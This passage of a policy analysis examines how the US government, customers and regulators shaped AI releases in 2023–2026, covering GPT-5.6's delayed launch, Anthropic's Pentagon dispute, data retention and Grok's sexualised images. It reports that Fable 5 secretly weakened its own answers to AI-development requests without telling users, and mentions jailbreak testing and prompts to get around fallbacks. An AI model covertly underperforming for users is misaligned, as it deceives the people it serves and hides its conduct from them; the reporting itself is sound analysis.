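OpenAI put the three models on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had announced the date two days earlier and immediately begun expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Citing Axios, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives.

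The table compares OpenAI's descriptions of the models on the two dates. The July details come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and IT Brief UK.

| | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20 companies | The public |
| Risk ratings | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | The same |
| Automated jailbreak testing | More than 700,000 GPU-hours | About 700,000 GPU-hours |
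| Review of conversations | A larger model reviews some cases that classifiers flag | A reasoning monitor also looks for harm that classifiers haven't flagged |
| After a block | The system withholds the answer | Users can retry with a less capable model |

OpenAI may have improved the monitor during the preview or only described it differently. The option to retry resembles the fallback on Fable 5. OpenAI also said in July that Sol's cyber guardrails blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The guardrails could be catching more attacks, blocking more innocent work, or both.

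These are modest changes, and no public account appears to identify a flaw that officials found and OpenAI then fixed. The government may have gained something useful in private, but as far as the public record goes, it got two more weeks for testing and for the first users to fix their systems.

### How voluntary was it?

OpenAI presented the limited launch as a response to a government request, whereas Anthropic faced a legal order. A White House official likewise disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

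Other reports describe something closer to a threat. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who also described such a warning, though both accounts may come from the same person. Lutnick's department had shut off Fable 5 two weeks earlier and could have sent OpenAI a similar letter the same day. If the call took place, the official was still right that OpenAI needed no permission, but Altman had good reason to act as if it did.

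OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales, while the order against Anthropic lasted 18. If OpenAI had known both numbers and cared only about lost days, it should have refused unless it thought an order was at least about 72% likely (13 divided by 18). But on 26 June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return. An order would also have brought the threat of criminal penalties and interrupted customers who had just started using the model. Refusing was therefore the worse choice even if an order was much less likely than 72%.

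Waiting was also cheaper than usual, because OpenAI's main rival could not sell its best model during the first few days of the preview.

OpenAI said it cooperated because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process. It objected to making such restrictions the long-term default because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and foreign partners. A person familiar with the company's thinking said OpenAI was unhappy but believed the arrangement was temporary, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

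In the same announcement, OpenAI gave a safety reason for releasing the model in phases, saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might misuse it. OpenAI restricted this release to about 20 customers because of the government's request, though the safety concern is a sensible reason to stage a release. On the day of the launch, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open one. OpenAI added the guardrails under its own policy.

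### The argument over informal licensing

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States was now licensing AI models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal system with "no consistent rules". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay from the day of the preview, argued that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed its author's warning that the executive order would in effect require approval.

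An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and a company refused a licence can usually learn why and appeal. The process GPT-5.6 went through had none of these protections. A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the export controls on Fable 5 because there was a government decision to challenge. A customer who sued over being left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have been told that OpenAI had chosen to limit the preview. The executive order also creates no rights enforceable against the government.

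The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case most fully. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, worries that a president could secretly favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It does not claim that either has happened. Its argument doesn't depend on these examples, because outsiders can't check whether officials are choosing fairly if they can't see how the choices are made.

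The defence of the request is that the government had no time for anything better. GPT-5.6 was ready in June, the framework was not due until August, and a law would have taken much longer. Sol was close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability, and OpenAI could not have undone an attack by withdrawing the model afterwards. A request was also much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic. Even some libertarians saw merit in a review process. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes a Cato Institute policy analyst who called the executive order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

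The need to act quickly is a good defence of what officials did in June, but it doesn't explain why they kept the finished framework private. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. The government could still publish the deadlines, the grounds for a decision and a way to contest it without revealing any test.

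The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The government would have more formal authority than it has now, but companies could contest how officials used it.

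### Reviews after July

The government continued to see models early. According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about its plans for Astra. Neither company appears to have described this as asking for permission.

The government may have intervened more than the public knows. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders realise and occasionally slows them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't name the models or give a number, so "several" could mean Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If it includes others, government intervention may have caused some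 delays that companies presented as their own decisions.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The most far-reaching request made public concerned research rather than a release. On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communications and payments secure. The agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made the request weeks before the report, and neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

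VandeHei's account, published three days later, supports the main claim. According to the account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

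News reports were again unclear about whether the government had made a request or given an order. Wheatley (2026) used "told" in the headline of *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, and also mentioned there that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. The Times and VandeHei both described a request, and no report identifies a legal power that the NSA invoked.

It isn't clear whether all the companies paused. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement announced no pause, but the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with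 new attacks. They also withheld their methods. These steps at least partly addressed the agency's concern about theft, whether or not the research had stopped.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for GPT-5.6. Publishing the exact reason for a pause could show an attacker which encryption to study, and organisations need time to replace it. The NSA also issued a public warning and technical guidance that week, sooner than the three companies had expected, and VandeHei reported that they all welcomed it.

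The companies also had less to lose by agreeing. Few customers would leave because a developer had stopped studying ciphers, whereas OpenAI had to keep a finished product from nearly all of its customers in June. But outsiders have no way to check whether a company has stopped a line of research that is comparable to seeing whether a model is on sale.

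## Customers who set conditions

Most customers can pressure a developer only by taking their money elsewhere, and they don't always want stricter guardrails. In the largest such dispute of 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused and lost the business. Later in the year, ordinary users and companies complained about Fable 5's guardrails and data rules, and Anthropic gave way on several points.

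### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two exceptions

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, and the developer can't add its own prohibitions. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion.

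Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended its two exceptions by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Better models could eventually remove the first objection but not the second. Anthropic accepted in a public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It added that its contracts had never included either use, so in its view the Pentagon was asking for something new.

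How much the exceptions mattered depends on what the law already forbids. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on readers' research into national security law, concludes that the laws on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules whenever it likes. For example, the Pentagon itself issues Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and in June President Trump ordered it to update the directive within 90 days. A developer that accepted "any lawful use" in February could find by autumn that the phrase covered more than it expected.

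### The refusal and the "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to Chatham House, no American company had received this label before.

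The government uses supply chain rules to keep out products that somebody could tamper with or sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that Claude was such a product because Anthropic could change its guardrails and weights and had refused to allow all lawful uses. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to news reports Anthropic submitted to the court, the contractor was Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

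Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and publicly denied ever objecting to particular military operations. It also told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The department still had some reason to worry, since a developer can change how a model behaves with each new version. But Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the customer could read, which would be odd if it were planning sabotage.

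The label was only one of several measures against the company. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it barred | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | In force |
| Designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Claude in military purchasing, under a narrower definition of risk | A judge set it aside in August |
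| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Any business with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Claude anywhere in the federal government | The same judge blocked it |

A defence contractor therefore can't use Claude in its Pentagon work but can use it in work for other customers. If Hegseth's wider order had survived, Anthropic could have lost every company that sells to the military.

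### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 act to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its challenge to the other measures went before Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. In March, Lin pointed out that the department had complained in its own records of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". In August, she called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

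On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 act. In the majority's reading, a supply chain risk exists if anyone can "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch didn't reassure the majority, because Anthropic trains each new version and the military can't use an old one forever.

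The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Anthropic objected that it had received no warning, but the majority considered any error harmless because the company later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned it down on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and Henderson concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

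The majority's concern about updates is reasonable, but it applies to every developer that keeps training its models. If the ability to update a model is enough to create a legal risk, the department can exclude almost any AI company whose terms it dislikes. An ordinary customer can stop buying from a supplier, but the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using that supplier's product in their military work.

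On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. As of early December, the court does not appear to have announced a decision, and the exclusion remains in force.

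### What rivals did, and what Anthropic lost

OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Altman at first seemed to suggest that the deal contained additional prohibitions, but Astral Codex Ten found little evidence that they restricted much. OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean uses that were lawful when the contract was signed. That reading would protect OpenAI against later rule changes only if the contract itself specifies it.

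The Pentagon had other suppliers before the dispute. By January it had chosen Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Replacing Claude still took months, because Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse data. The department announced in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

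At least one part of the Defense Department was reluctant to give up Anthropic's strongest models. In July Chatham House noted reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the department's National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Rival models could evidently replace Claude for many tasks, but perhaps not yet for hacking.

The terminated contract was worth an estimated $200 million. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its share sale. Anthropic has an incentive to estimate high because it is asking a court for help, and it isn't clear how much of that sum comes from measures that Lin later blocked. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

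Other investors were less worried. Herrera and Nolan reported that by mid-June Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. The lost contract was worth about 0.3% of the amount raised. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers or employees who approved of it, but there are no good public figures for that.

### The directive of 5 June

Two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the exclusion, Trump issued a directive on how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

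As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing threat information and other critical missions, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

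Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the directive as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The directive's text is less direct, referring to the ability to prevent use or disable a system, which a written prohibition on one kind of use doesn't by itself give a developer. But a developer could try to enforce the prohibition by changing the model or cutting off access, so agencies could easily read the directive as Crowell & Moring does. According to Chatham House, some policy experts consider the directive a response to the Anthropic dispute, and the timing makes that plausible.

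The directive probably matters most to the companies that replaced Anthropic, since Anthropic was already shut out. A supplier that develops doubts about a military use after signing now risks losing more than that contract. Trump also told agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several suppliers, which makes each one easier to replace.

Trump's directive also sets some safety conditions. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them and may not use them for unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't replace Anthropic's exception, because Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance even where it was legal.

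### Why Anthropic refused the Pentagon but settled with Commerce

Four months after refusing Hegseth, Anthropic accepted the Commerce Department's terms for bringing back Fable 5. It had also declined to withdraw the model before the order arrived.

| | Pentagon, February 2026 | Commerce, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Remove two limits on use | Block one jailbreak technique and cooperate more |
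| Immediate loss | Pentagon business, starting with a contract worth about $200 million | All sales of its two newest models |
| Penalty for carrying on as before | Exclusion from military work | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Business left to Anthropic | Nearly all its commercial customers | Older models only |
| Effect of giving in | Claude available for uses it opposed | More mistaken blocks for programmers |

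The loss was much smaller in the Pentagon case, at least as it looked in February. Anthropic could give up that contract and keep selling its best models to everyone else, whereas the Commerce order took its two newest models away from every customer. Even if the Pentagon's measures cost Anthropic billions, most of its market was still open.

The two measures also differ in what they require of Anthropic. The company would have faced prosecution if it had disobeyed Commerce's order. Under the Pentagon's exclusion, the department and its contractors remove the software themselves, so Anthropic can go on refusing for years without breaking a law.

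The size of the loss is only part of the explanation. Commerce asked for an additional guardrail, and Anthropic adds guardrails regularly. It thought this one unnecessary, but adding it didn't conflict with the company's principles. Hegseth asked Anthropic to permit uses it considered unsafe or wrong. Some employees had presumably joined because the company restricted such uses, so agreeing could have harmed it more than losing the contract.

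Anthropic may also have been protecting its commercially valuable reputation as the careful AI company. Outsiders can't easily tell this motive from principle, since either would lead it to refuse. Anthropic kept to its position after losing in the D.C. Circuit in September, less than two months before it listed its shares, when ending the dispute would have been especially useful. That is some evidence of principle, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon was still offering to take Anthropic back if it agreed.

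Competition worked against Anthropic in both disputes, but in February it didn't change the company's decision. OpenAI's willingness to sell without the same limits made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Claude. It also limited what Anthropic's refusal achieved, because the military could use another model in autonomous weapons even if Anthropic withheld its own.

### The hidden restriction on AI development

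Users objected to one of Fable 5's guardrails within hours of the launch on 9 June, and Anthropic announced a change the next day. The guardrail applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them or on AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage in the 319-page system card that revealed the guardrail.

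Users were told when Fable 5 passed a request about hacking or biology to a weaker model. For requests about AI development, Anthropic instead made Fable 5 itself less effective without telling the user. It could do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or using a version with slightly retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

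Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers' work now that models had begun to accelerate their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and it said the guardrail would let it avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The restriction alarmed many more people than it affected, because nobody could tell whether it affected them. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 about training a model couldn't know whether the cause was an ordinary error or the restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported complaints from researchers who publish their models and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was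 an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others.

Howard's objection is hard to dismiss. If automated AI research is dangerous, it is also dangerous when Anthropic does it, unless Anthropic is much more careful than everyone else. The restriction also protected the company from competitors, whether or not that was its purpose.

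Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that people can probe a visible guardrail to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden guardrail more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives.

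| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI development work restricted? | Yes | Yes |
| Who answers a flagged request? | A weakened Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Does the user find out? | No | Yes, every time |
| Mistaken blocks | Very few, according to Anthropic | Possibly more while Anthropic refined the classifiers |

Anthropic responded quickly to complaints by making the restriction visible, but it didn't remove it, though Willison thought it should have. Users had little time to notice the difference, because Fable 5 went offline on 12 June.

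The concession was a small one for Anthropic, because the guardrail affected little traffic and the company already had a working fallback system. Keeping the guardrail hidden would have risked much more, since businesses might have started to doubt Fable 5's answers on other subjects too. No law or order required Anthropic to reverse the policy, and it acted too quickly for lost sales to be the reason, though fear of losing them may have contributed.

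### Businesses and data retention

Business customers took longer to get what they wanted. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode the zero-retention agreements some of them had negotiated, and that they could not opt out. A customer that insisted on its old terms had to avoid the model.

Microsoft reportedly did this in part. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026), it limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy. Microsoft was also selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers, so it evidently didn't object to the model itself.

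Customers who disliked the rule got another option in late July, when Anthropic launched Opus 5, which was cheaper to run, outperformed Fable 5 at many tasks and came without data retention, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In August OpenAI introduced a policy similar to the one Anthropic would later adopt, according to The Stack.

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers hold the data themselves. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare and law, TechRadar reported. Many, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own staff to review any conversation that the automated monitoring flagged. A bank or hospital may have legal duties to keep its data confidential, and it can supervise its own employees more easily than Anthropic's.

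Press reports that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement overstated the change. All commercial customers can still use Fable 5 and its successors under the standard policy, and Anthropic is introducing the new system in phases, beginning in autumn 2026. The new system gives customers more control over their data but keeps the guardrail, because automated monitoring continues and customers have to retain the data for it.

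Competition may well have affected the timing. Willing described Anthropic's announcement as following OpenAI's adoption of zero data retention. Customers had complained since June, but by August they could point to a rival with better terms. But Anthropic was probably already working on the system, since it could hardly have designed it with 100 customers in the few weeks after OpenAI's change.

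### Complaints about blocked requests

The evidence that Anthropic lost customers because of overblocking is weaker. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its guardrails (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla is in a position to see which models customers choose, but also sells a way to switch between them and gave no numbers. Anthropic hasn't published figures on lost customers either.

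When programmers complained in July about the classifier Anthropic had added to settle with Commerce, the company promised to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests", *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported. In September, it made the guardrails on Fable 5.1 less intrusive. That release also cut the price of reusing text the model had already processed, by 75%. Axios presented the release as an effort to retain customers.

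Anthropic said at launch that it would start cautiously and improve the guardrails, so it would probably have narrowed them eventually even without complaints. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined the company, publicly called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Customers gave Anthropic a reason to act sooner and examples of mistakes to fix. Published data don't show how much customers changed the outcome.

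### Have customers or insurers made a developer add guardrails?

No published contract, purchasing rule or insurance policy appears to have made a leading developer add a guardrail against misuse by the public. Private contracts may require such guardrails, but there is little evidence that they do.

The closest examples concern customers' own needs. Trump's June directive requires systems that the military can control, and the businesses that helped design Anthropic's new data system wanted to protect their own information. Forrester advised companies to write explicit obligations on AI, data and safety into contracts with suppliers that use Fable 5, and to make new suppliers disclose which models and guardrails they rely on. These terms would mostly bind software suppliers, who might pass some of the demands on to Anthropic.

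Guardrails sometimes block a customer's own work, but the people they protect from cyberattacks are usually not the customer. Most customers therefore have more reason to ask for fewer blocks than for stronger ones. Forrester expected the first document security teams shared about Fable 5 to be a list of prompts for getting around its fallbacks. Amazon, by contrast, reported a jailbreak to the government, but it is also an investor in Anthropic and a cloud provider.

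Insurers could have a stronger reason to demand guardrails. If a policy covered a developer's liability for attacks carried out with its model, the insurer would pay for the harm to outsiders. It could charge developers with weak guardrails more or refuse to cover them. This would work only if courts held developers liable for such attacks and insurers could tell strong guardrails from weak ones.

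## Consumer and privacy regulators, and AI laws

A regulator, unlike a customer, can block a product across a whole country. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and three Asian governments blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. OpenAI and xAI each changed their products within weeks. Laws that apply to every large AI developer work more slowly, and most of them require companies to publish and report information but don't let officials stop a release.

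### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy, according to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect closed the service. Altman replied that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stopped offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

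The Garante was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, so it didn't need a law about AI. The GDPR covers almost any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU.

On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order suspended. The table is based on the Garante's press release, *ChatGPT* (2023).

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 |
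|---|---|
| Explain on the website how ChatGPT processes data, and show this to people in Italy before they sign up | 30 April |
| Ask new users to declare that they are adults, and ask existing users their age | 30 April |
| Base training on users' data on their consent or on "legitimate interest", not on a contract with them | 30 April |
| Let people, including non-users, correct or erase false information about themselves and object to the use of their data | 30 April |
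| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for checking ages properly | 31 May |
| Keep out children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent | 30 September |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that the Garante was satisfied with OpenAI's cooperation, and that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe. The changes were largely to notices, forms and settings. OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model, and a child could get past the first age check by lying. Because the conditions were so easy to meet, OpenAI had little reason to resist them, even though Italy was a small part of its market. OpenAI also had a clear list of conditions, which Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department restricted Fable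 5.

Within 17 days, OpenAI satisfied the Garante's conditions for reopening ChatGPT. The regulator later found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign, which was due after the service reopened. OpenAI contested that finding, but the sequence suggests why a regulator might want its most important conditions met before lifting an order.

### The fine and the appeal

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not tell people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach and had no system for checking ages, and it ordered a new six-month information campaign.

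OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court accepted OpenAI's argument that the Garante was no longer the right regulator (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU base in one country deals mostly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

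The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and said it had sent Ireland the files on continuing violations. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. An unfinished case has to move to the new lead authority, so the Garante should have handed over all of it instead of deciding it in November 2024.

The ruling left Europe with no surviving penalty for the way ChatGPT was launched, though its reasoning doesn't clear OpenAI of breaking privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, calls the fine the only final GDPR decision about that period and notes that the Garante might appeal.

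The emergency order achieved much more than the fine. It shut OpenAI out of a market from the first day and produced changes within a month, while the fine took 19 months to impose and was then overturned. The timing of this case also shows that a developer can weaken a national regulator's power over it by opening an office elsewhere in the EU, although the GDPR still allows national authorities to take urgent measures for up to three months.

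### Grok's sexualised images

The dispute over Grok concerned guardrails more directly. In December 2025 xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, let everyone on the social network X use Grok to generate and edit images. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that put the number of sexualised images of children at more than 23,000.

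Competitors had not forced xAI to be this permissive, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused when Reuters reporters tried similar requests. xAI had marketed Grok as answering "spicy" questions that other systems reject, so its weak guardrails were partly a way to stand out. It had also invested little in preventing harm. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

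The table shows how the restrictions and the outside pressure followed each other.

| January 2026 | Outside pressure | What happened to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| By 9 January | | X limits image generation and editing to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia | |
| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | |
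| 14 January | | X says it has stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 15 January | The Philippines announces a ban | |
| 23 January | | Malaysia and the Philippines lift their bans |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation of X | |

The first restriction probably wasn't a response to the national blocks, since Fortune (2026) reported it on 9 January, the day before Indonesia acted. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) presents it as a response to them. The restriction followed the Commission's order and much public criticism. An expert told Fortune that it was a "blunt instrument", since anyone could buy a month's subscription. Virginia's attorney general later complained that it merely made the images profitable.

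Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the second restriction, which also covered paying users, came after two blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation. Apple was also pressing xAI that month, so no single threat clearly explains the change.

### Did the restrictions work?

They worked best where the public could see the results. Grok's account on X no longer produced as many sexualized images, but the separate chatbot kept making them. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27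 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the tests don't show how Grok handled the most clearly illegal requests. In a separate analysis from mid-January, an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content examined showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*).

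By the time of the second Reuters test, two of the three countries had let Grok back in. The governments had made their bans conditional from the beginning. According to the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, xAI and X had to show that they complied with local law and had stronger protections that worked before an image was made, instead of relying on users to report it afterwards. Malaysia lifted its ban after confirming that the companies had added measures, while Marketing-Interactive reported that the Philippines lifted its ban based on a commitment to make corrections. Indonesia restored access about a week later and promised to keep checking. Dataconomy reported that Indonesia could reinstate the ban if it found further violations.

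The Reuters reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X had announced further restrictions in unspecified places where such images are illegal, so the Reuters results don't prove that these governments settled too early. But a block lasting a week or two guarantees little unless officials run their own tests afterwards.

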